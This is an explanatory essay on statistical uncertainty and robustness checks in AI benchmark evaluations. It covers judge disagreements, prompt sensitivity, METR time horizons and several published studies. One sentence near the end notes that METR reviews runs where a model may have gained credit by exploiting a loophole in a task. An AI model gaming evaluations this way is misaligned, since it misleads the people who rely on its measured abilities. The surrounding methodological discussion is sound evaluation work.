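Evaluators sometimes want to know the best that a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to score every model in the same way, but to choose how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on their goal. A poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. The spread across prompts is not an uncertainty here, because the evaluator wants the top of the range. But the highest of several scores is partly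 luck. If ten templates differ only by random noise of 1.0 point, the best of them will on average look 1.5 points better than it is. Choosing the template on one set of questions and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

### A check with a second judge

Suppose a judge model marks 800 of 1,000 answers correct, for a score of 80 per cent. As a check, the evaluator gives the same answers to a second judge, which changes 25 verdicts from wrong to correct and 5 from correct to wrong. The score rises by 2.0 percentage points.

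The standard error of the score is 1.3 points, so the shift is only 1.6 times as large and may seem unremarkable. But this is the wrong comparison, because both judges marked the same answers to the same questions. The discrepancy comes entirely from the 30 changed verdicts. To find its standard deviation, σΔ, the evaluator gives each question +1 if its verdict rose, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. The average is 0.020 and the average square is 0.030, so

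σΔ = √(0.030 − 0.020²)/√1000 = 0.0054

or 0.54 points. The shift is 3.7σΔ. If the judges differed only at random, so that changes in each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about one time in 3,000.

The evaluator should therefore read the changed verdicts, which takes a few minutes. Suppose 21 of the 25 upgraded answers were right but in a form that the original judge rejected, such as "50 years" where the key had "fifty years". Suppose also that the other 4 were wrong, as were all 5 downgraded answers. The corrected count is then 800 + 21 − 5 = 816, and the result is 81.6 ± 1.2 per cent. The evaluator should also fix the original judge's instructions before using it again.

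The judges may also make the same mistakes, which this comparison cannot reveal. If the evaluator reads a random sample of 100 of the 970 unchanged verdicts and finds nothing wrong, up to about 3 per cent of the 970 could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence. That is nearly 30 verdicts, about as many as the judges disagreed on. The International Network recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which tests for such mistakes if the sample is large enough.

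Reading the verdicts is less conclusive when there is no answer key. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied a safety benchmark in which judges decide whether a model's response is acceptable. With 141 responses and three judges, differences related to the judges accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the average score, while the main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Most responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline ones.

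If two judges are equally credible after the evaluator has looked into their disagreements, they are like two equally credible physics models. By the rough formula for that case, scores of 80 and 82 give 81 with an uncertainty of 2.0/√2, or 1.4 points, from the choice of judge. Messing's error formula also includes a term for judges, although Messing treats them as deliberate choices rather than a random sample. Messing acknowledges that the resulting interval is too wide for a claim about one fixed panel, and advises recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', so that a faulty judge doesn't simply make the error larger.

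Changing a judge's own prompt can affect its results more than random variation does. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's alignment score by at most 0.6 points, while small changes to the instructions could move it by 1 to 5 points. One of these changes removed an instruction to give full marks by default. Removing that instruction changes the marking policy, so the evaluator should decide which policy is right rather than average over the two.

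### An uncertainty evaluation with ten templates

Now suppose the claim covers the prompts that users might write. The evaluator draws ten templates at random from a large collection of real ones, runs all 1,000 questions with each, and gets an average of 80 per cent. The true spread between templates, meaning the standard deviation of their scores once random noise is removed, is 3 points. The average of ten templates then has an error of 3/√10 = 0.95 points from the choice of templates. Adding this in quadrature to the 1.3 points from the questions gives

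√(1.26² + 0.95²) = 1.6 points

This is slightly too cautious, because the 1.3 points include the randomness of a single answer to each question, and averaging ten answers reduces that randomness. The same randomness will make the observed scores of the ten templates scatter by a little more than 3 points, so using the observed scatter in place of the true spread would count some of the randomness twice.

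The table shows the total error for other numbers of questions and templates.

| Number of questions | Error with one template | Error with ten templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Asking ten times as many questions with one template barely reduces the error, because the choice of template affects every question. This makes it a systematic uncertainty, like the uncertainty in a detector's efficiency. An evaluator who ignored it would report an error of 0.4 points for 10,000 questions when the real error was 3.0.

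Messing demonstrated this problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing replaced the voters with three judges and five prompts and treated the average over all of them as the true value. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals from a single judge and prompt contained this value about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78 per cent of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true value.

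The hardest part of this evaluation is deciding which population of prompts the templates represent. Ten paraphrases written by a language model may be much more alike than prompts from ten users, which would make the spread too small, while ten deliberately awkward prompts would make it too large. A physicist can usually take σ_a from a calibration. The closest equivalent here is a collection of prompts from the people the claim is about.

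### What cancels when two models are compared

Most people who read benchmark scores want to know which model is better. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent and model B scores 82 per cent on the same 1,000 questions. B alone is right on 90 of them and A alone on 70. By the same calculation as for the two judges, the difference of 2.0 points has an error of 1.3. Treating the scores as independent would give a larger error, 1.8, because it ignores that both models get many of the same questions right or wrong. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so its effect partly cancels in the difference.

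The randomness of each model's answers does not cancel, but averaging over several runs reduces it. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them. If the evaluator ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different at the 5 per cent level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these comparisons, points out that without such averaging, one model's scores from two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

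The effect of a prompt template cancels out of the difference between two models' scores only if it is the same for both models. Suppose each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across templates. If the correlation between the models' scores is 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 − 2 × 0.9 × 9) = 1.3 points, and averaging over ten templates reduces its contribution to the error to 0.4 points. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the difference is 4.2 points and the contribution is 1.3 points.

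The same is true of judges and tools. A judge biases the difference between two models' scores if it marks one down for how it formats answers, but has little effect on the difference if it is equally strict with both. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Messing estimated that the fit between a model and its scaffold shifts the model's score by about 3.5 points, apart from any effect common to all models. When two models are tested with the same scaffold, this adds about 3.5 × √2, or 5 points, to the error on a claim about which is better in general, but nothing to the error on a claim about which is better with that scaffold.

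### When the scorer causes the spread

Many researchers have reported that rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found this odd because developers train these models to follow instructions in many forms. They tested whether the models or the scoring caused the changes.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not contribute to the differences. For five of the benchmarks, they compared a conventional scoring method with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the tested model's answer meant the same thing.

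For free-form answers, the conventional method was a rule that extracted the model's answer or counted the words it shared with the correct one, so "50 years" would get only half marks if the key was "fifty years". For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scorer compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and took the highest as the model's choice, without using a written answer. This can go wrong when a template asks for a full sentence, because the model is then less likely to start with an option's letter.

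The difference was largest for a small Google model, Gemma-2, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, so it is probably a slip for 1.7.)

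Hua and colleagues also compared the models' rankings across templates. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means that every template gave the same ranking. The last column gives the share of questions that one model got right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. Three people marked that model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Same verdict with all 12 templates |
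|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The table compares the same models under both methods. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA-Diamond with the judge, but that figure includes three stronger commercial models that they could not score conventionally. Strong models tend to stay at the top whatever the template, which raises the correlation. Among the four open models, the rankings on GPQA-Diamond still changed substantially.

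Scoring by rule can give stable rankings. On MATH, the rule-based scorer recognises different ways of writing the same mathematical expression, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Two comparisons also supported the judge's scores. A second judge gave nearly the same averages on ARC-Challenge, and the human markers agreed closely with Gemini on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where they also agreed less with one another.

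One weakness of the study is that, for the multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge read written answers while the conventional method used probabilities, so the study changed how the model responded as well as how it was scored. The result still shows that most of the apparent sensitivity on ARC-Challenge came from the test. In Barlow's terms, rewording the prompt was a check, and it failed because the scorer was faulty.

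Messing found a similar fault in one of five prompt templates for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses ran into the length limit before giving an answer, so Messing excluded it. Across the other four templates, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent, and prompts accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. Including the faulty template and counting its unfinished responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70 per cent, making wording look like the main source of uncertainty.

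### Frontier models and damaged prompts

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- word-level damage, such as typos, missing small words and stray spaces;
- padding, which puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt;
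- added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal;
- paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-4o.

The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the six benchmarks. Each drop is in percentage points and is for the change in its group that lowered scores the most.

| Model | Original score | Word-level damage | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
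| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing the worst change in each group overstates the typical drop. The text was also heavily damaged, with each word having a 50 per cent chance of a typo at the default setting. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores. The drops varied widely between benchmarks, and resampling the six gave a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 17 points for GPT-5's largest word-level drop.

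Romanou and colleagues then divided the variance into a part due to questions and a part due to prompts. If pᵢ is the fraction of versions of question i that a model answers correctly, the question part is the variance of pᵢ across questions. The prompt part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero if the model gets either all or none of the versions of each question right. The "brittleness" score is the prompt part divided by the total variance. It was around a half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

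Each version ran only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as an effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore call the prompt part an upper bound. They also note that harsher changes would automatically raise it, so the score measures a model's response to this particular set of changes.

A benchmark score can be stable even when the brittleness score is high. Suppose the model always gets 600 questions right and gets the other 400 right half the time, and that the wording, not luck, decides the outcome on those 400. The prompt part is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 and the question part is 0.06, so the brittleness score is 0.10/0.16, or 63 per cent. But if the wording affects each question independently, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the overall score varies by only about 1.0 point from one wording to another.

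### How far the two studies conflict

This explains part of the apparent disagreement, because the headline results measure different things. Hua and colleagues mainly report how much the average score moves, while Romanou and colleagues report how often individual questions change between right and wrong. The human markers in *Flaw or Artifact?* also found many such changes, with verdicts on 48 per cent of GPQA-Diamond questions varying across the 12 templates. GPQA was also one of the two benchmarks in *Brittlebench* where prompts accounted for more than half the variance. Yet when Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged only from 74 to 80 per cent, and repeated runs of one setup varied by about as much.

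The studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues rewrote the instructions and left the question intact, while the largest drops for Claude and GPT-5 in *Brittlebench* came from damaging the words. The studies come closest on paraphrases, where the largest drop for every *Brittlebench* model except GPT-5 was 1.2 points or less. *Flaw or Artifact?* has no evidence about typos, so it can't rule out a real weakness to them.

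Scoring may still explain some of the drops in *Brittlebench*. Models had to put the chosen letter inside a special answer tag, and the scorer ignored everything else, so a model that picked the right option but left out the tag would get no credit. Hua and colleagues criticise this kind of rigid matching. It seems to have affected Llama 3.1-8B, which scored 10.7 per cent when its prompts included a few worked examples and were enclosed in quotation marks. Random guessing would get roughly 20 to 25 per cent. A model is unlikely to do so much worse than chance by choosing wrong options, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable.

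*Brittlebench* includes a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 that leaves out questions where the program could not extract an answer. In that analysis, three kinds of word-level damage lowered the model's accuracy by about 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same three kinds in the main results. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the drop came from failed extraction. But accuracy still fell when those questions were left out, and re-marking the original answers with a judge model could show how large the drop really is.

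As with cut-off answers, leaving out the tag is a real failure only if the claim is about a model working inside a program that needs the tag. Otherwise, the scorer should accept any clear answer.

A real drop in scores should not automatically be treated as an error bar, because it may be a bias that the evaluator can correct. Typos nearly always lowered the scores in *Brittlebench*, so a score from clean prompts probably overstates a model's accuracy for people who make typos. If users' typos lower that accuracy by 4 ± 1 points, the evaluator should correct for them, as with the steel ruler, by subtracting 4 points from a clean score of 80 per cent and including the 1 point in the error.

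## How have published AI evaluations used their sensitivity analyses?

AI evaluators often rerun a test with another judge, prompt, set of tasks or statistical model, and report the results under the heading "robustness" or "sensitivity". Either heading can cover both checks for mistakes and estimates of uncertainty, so readers have to work out what each rerun is for. The examples below date from 2025 and 2026 and are not a random sample.

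### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, and explains the measure on a regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in hours of work for a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. As of the May 2026 update, METR was using a task set called Time Horizon 1.1, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

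In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula. If a model has a time horizon of h, its chance of success on a task that takes a human a time t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives the tasks in large families less weight. To find a confidence interval, it resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The intervals are wide. In another note, METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

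The interval covers only some of METR's choices.

| Choice | How METR treats it | Effect on recent models' 50 per cent horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks, and luck in the attempts | In the interval | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Weighting of tasks | Same rule in every resample | Not varied in the interval |
| Scoring | People review suspicious runs and correct scores before the fit | Not varied in the interval |
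| Shape of the success curve | Separate analysis | Up to 35% lower |
| Including public tasks | Separate analysis | Usually a change of 5–10% without them, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Human completion times | Separate analysis | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |

METR published the note on assumptions after finding a mistake. Its fitting program had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too flat, and removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Although this change was well inside the intervals, METR corrected the results, as Barlow would advise, instead of treating the shift as an uncertainty.

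METR then looked for further problems by fitting the data in eleven other ways. For Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods.

METR also ran a check with a known correct outcome. It changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Better results should not lower the horizon, but it fell from 12 hours to 9. The shape of the curve caused this. To allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, the original fit has to flatten the whole curve, which moves its halfway point towards longer tasks. By the formula, the original fit implies that Opus 4.6 fails about 2 per cent of one-minute tasks, and the new fit implies about 0.3 per cent.

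This check failed, which is good evidence that the standard curve is the wrong shape, but it is less clear which shape should replace it. METR tested each method by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. A curve with the same steepness for every model did best, but several others did about as well. The choice among them is a real source of uncertainty, like the choice of a background function in physics.

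METR says that reasonable choices "generally still leave us inside the CIs" (confidence intervals). Staying inside the intervals is too lenient a test for mistakes, because every method uses the same tasks and attempts. It also doesn't show that the uncertainty from these choices is negligible. Suppose the interval extends by a factor of 2 each way and the choice of curve could independently change the horizon by 35 per cent. Adding the two in quadrature on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of about 2.3. But METR found that most of the alternatives lower recent models' horizons, so it would be wrong to widen the interval equally in both directions. It would be better to apply a correction with its own uncertainty, as with typos in prompts.

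The same is true of the human completion times. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are likely to have times that are too high, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra noise to the times, refitted the curve, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For example, if doubling the variance of the noise raised a horizon by 43 per cent, removing the noise should divide it by 1.43, a fall of 30 per cent. METR expects an effect and has data on the size of the noise, so this is an uncertainty evaluation by both of Barlow's questions. The published interval does not include this effect, though METR acknowledges this and how uncertain the extrapolation is.

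Leaving out the public tasks is a check, because a developer might have trained its model on them. Dropping these 34 of the 228 tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR sensibly looked for the cause, and found that nearly all of the change came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic, which developed the model, said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also knew that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this type of problem, and concluded that the scores were probably legitimate. METR could also estimate how large a change to expect from chance by fitting the curve with and without the public tasks in every resample.

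For the most capable models, METR has added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is better than relying on a wider error bar, because there is too little data above 16 hours to check whether the curve has the right shape. The calorimeter calibration that failed outside its range had the same problem.

### Overlapping tasks and a new estimand

When METR replaced its original tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, it compared how fast horizons grew under each set. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with the new set. The doubling time over the whole period stayed within the old confidence interval, but METR (2026) pointed out that this interval describes how much results would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two sets overlap substantially, so their results should agree more closely than that.

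METR also thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which slightly changes "the quantity being estimated". If so, part of the difference in results comes from estimating a different quantity, not from a mistake or uncertainty in the old result.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, found four reasonable models that fit the data about equally well and give similar past trends but very different forecasts. A forecast's error range should therefore account for the choice of trend, even if that choice hardly affects today's horizons.

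### A second judge that reversed two models

In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) asked 20 open models to fill in the one to three sentences missing from each of 9,142 passages. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each attempt from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as fluency and consistency, and the score was the average rating.

Hossain and colleagues reran their evaluation in two ways on a tenth of the passages. They first generated answers with five random seeds, and the scores had standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.044. This is an uncertainty evaluation, and it shows that randomness in generating the answers has little effect on the scores. On the full set, the standard deviations should be about √10 times smaller, or at most 0.014.

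They then had a second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mark two pairs of models.

| First model minus second | Difference, GPT-4.1-mini | Difference, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B minus DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | +0.224 | +0.220 |
| OLMo-2-13B minus Mistral-Nemo, with step-by-step reasoning | −0.131 | +0.179 |

The judges agreed almost exactly about the first pair but disagreed about which model was better in the second. The difference between OLMo and Mistral-Nemo changed by 0.310 between judges. Its standard deviation across seeds is only about 0.04, so random variation in the generated answers is very unlikely to explain the change.

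Hossain and colleagues had set no threshold for passing the check. They concluded that close rankings can depend on the judge, but left the main scores unchanged and without error bars. If the judges are equally credible, the rough formula for two models of equal standing gives a difference of 0.02 ± 0.22 between OLMo and Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4.1-mini also scored the two almost equally on the full set, at 3.894 and 3.907.

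The 0.310 also matters for the other rankings, because 15 of the other 19 models scored within 0.310 of the leader, Gemma-2-2B, with the same moderately detailed instructions. A new judge would not necessarily overturn Gemma's lead, since its advantage over DeepSeek barely moved. Two pairs are too few to show which result is typical. Reading passages on which the judges disagreed about OLMo could show whether one judge is penalising something irrelevant.

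The reruns also contain a discrepancy that the discussion of robustness does not mention. For all four models, scores were 0.24 to 0.34 higher on the tenth than on the full set. If the tenth was a random sample of about 914 passages, the standard deviation of this difference should be at most about 0.06, even with the widest possible spread of marks on a scale from 1 to 5. The observed differences are at least four times that. Perhaps the tenth contained easier passages, or the scoring changed. Either could affect how well the reruns represent the main results.

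### Why 5 per cent?

Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, tested whether Google's Gemini could help with peer review. Using 246 articles from information systems journals, they asked it to reproduce keywords and abstracts, compare pairs of articles, score articles out of 10, and write critiques. They also varied the prompts by paraphrasing them, adding or removing material, or making the instructions more or less specific. Of the 58 resulting deviations, 39 were below 5 per cent, which they took as evidence of "strong robustness".

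They gave no reason for choosing 5 per cent, and its meaning depends on the measure.

| Measure | Average | 5% of the average | Standard deviation between articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's score for an article | 8.3 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of Gemini's abstracts (how varied the wording is) | 6.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Overlap between Gemini's keywords and the authors' | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.056 |

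A new prompt could raise the average score by 0.4, most of a standard deviation between articles, and still pass. For keywords, a shift of only a twentieth of a standard deviation would reach the limit. The middle row is the most serious problem. The study found that Gemini's abstracts have lower entropy than the authors' abstracts, 6.36 compared with 6.67. That difference is less than 5 per cent, so a new prompt could remove it and the result would still count as evidence of robustness.

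A threshold for a check should be based on σΔ, while a threshold for claiming that the conclusion holds whatever the prompt should be based on the smallest change that would alter the conclusion. If σΔ were 5 per cent, about 68 per cent of deviations would fall below it by chance, close to the study's 39 out of 58 (67 per cent). But nothing in the study suggests that σΔ is 5 per cent, and it would differ between measures anyway.

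The count of 58 also overstates how much was tested. The deviations come from 18 changes of prompt, and 40 of them are eight different measures of the same five changes to the abstract task. None of the 58 concerns the critiques. Li and colleagues also contradict themselves about paraphrasing. They list it among the changes that caused larger deviations but later describe it as the kind of change that mattered least.

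Li and colleagues draw conclusions about language models in general, not about one fixed prompt, so the prompt is an uncertain input. The spread across prompts should contribute to the uncertainty, but they treated the reruns as checks and left their results unchanged. Their broad advice not to use language models unchecked in peer review may well still hold, because they estimated that Gemini made the wrong choice in 22 to 41 per cent of comparisons between articles, and modest changes to those figures would not make it reliable.

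### Nine results, retested

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often rank models in different orders. For example, the accuracy score of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues defined their retests unusually clearly, reducing their main findings to nine statistics and stating what would count as a pass for each. One finding is that capabilities benchmarks agree with one another more than safety benchmarks do. Its statistic is the average correlation among capabilities benchmarks minus the average among safety benchmarks, and it passes if it is above zero.

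Desai and colleagues first divided the models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of the nine results passed in both groups. The ninth kept the same sign, but its confidence interval widened enough to include zero. They attributed the wider interval to the smaller samples, which is reasonable.

Most of these criteria test the direction of a result, not its size. The difference between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones, which passes because both differences are in the same direction. The direction therefore seems secure, but anyone using the overall figure of 0.29 would need to know whether chance could explain the change from 0.21 to 0.38.

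For the second retest, Desai and colleagues replaced the judge Qwen3-30B with Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks about refusing requests. All nine results passed, and none moved by more than 0.06. However, four of the nine do not use any of these benchmarks, so they could not have changed. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that some results are unchanged "by construction". The retest therefore tested only five results, all of which passed.

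The retest also does little to address one of the concerns that motivated it, that the benchmarks might agree partly because they shared a judge. Desai and colleagues replaced the judge on all four benchmarks together, so the four still shared one. This shows that the results don't depend on Qwen in particular. To find out whether sharing a judge matters, they could have had Qwen mark two of the benchmarks and Llama the other two. If the correlations between benchmarks with different judges had dropped, the shared judge would have explained part of the agreement.

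### Checking the test first

Before any of this, Desai and colleagues checked their scores against HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results that included three of the same models. On four benchmarks with free-form answers, the three models ranked in a different order than in HELM. Desai and colleagues found the reasons by reading the answers. On one benchmark, a model had produced nothing the scorer could mark. The instructions for another, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models got none of those 52 right. They dropped all four benchmarks, along with four others on which the best models scored too close to the average model.

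Desai and colleagues were right not to treat these differences as uncertainty, but they applied the test unevenly. The ten benchmarks they kept had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with HELM. The four with free-form answers matched HELM's order, apart from one tie, so the six multiple-choice benchmarks must have averaged only about 0.6. With three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so some of the six must have ranked the models differently too. They kept these six because answer format is much less of a problem in multiple-choice tests and most of the scores were close to HELM's. That is defensible, but it means they made different decisions about benchmarks that failed in the same way.

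*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-examined six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and marking errors. The best models performed strongly once the experts allowed for these flaws, so the published scores had substantially understated the models' ability.

Re-marking only the answers that were marked wrong can bias the score, because it can only raise it. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, its answer stays marked right. A fair review would sample both the answers marked right and those marked wrong. METR looks for problems in both directions. It reviews runs in which a model may have gained credit by exploiting a loophole, repairs faulty tasks, and checks that models had enough tokens to finish.

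Using language models as measuring instruments can also cause mistakes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used models to score the written reasons that people gave for their forecasts of world events. The scores predicted forecasters' accuracy, with a correlation of 0.51. But the scores might have reflected outcomes the model had memorized, so the researchers applied the method to forecasts collected after the model's training data ended. The correlation was 0.46. If memorization had produced the original result, most of the correlation should have disappeared. This is stronger evidence against memorization than rewording the prompt, because a new prompt would not remove memorized outcomes.

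Their plan for other checks was less even-handed, because it allowed for sensitivity analyses only if the new method beat older ones. A mistake can also hide a real effect, and this rule would make them less likely to find such a mistake.

### Common patterns and official guidance

These evaluators generally handled clear mistakes well. METR corrected its fit, Desai and colleagues removed faulty benchmarks, and the physics experts corrected the marking. None of the studies added the shifts from passed checks to its error bars, so none inflated them in the way Barlow complains about in physics.

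The more common problem is reporting the effects of uncertain inputs only in a separate analysis. This happened with METR's completion times, Hossain and colleagues' judges, and Li and colleagues' prompts. A reader who relies on the headline result and its error, if it has one, will be too confident. The criteria for passing a check also varied widely, from staying inside a confidence interval to keeping the same sign, and none of the comparisons used σΔ.

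Official guidance partly addresses how to tell a check for mistakes from an estimate of uncertainty. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions, which helps an evaluator decide whether the error should include the choice of questions. But a rerun can be a check or an uncertainty evaluation whichever kind of accuracy is being claimed. The International Network advises comparing automated scores with human judgements, which is a check on the scorer, and matching the prompts and settings to the goal of the test, which concerns the estimand. An evaluator who followed all of this advice would still have to decide whether a shift of 0.3 between two judges meant that one was faulty or that both were reasonable.
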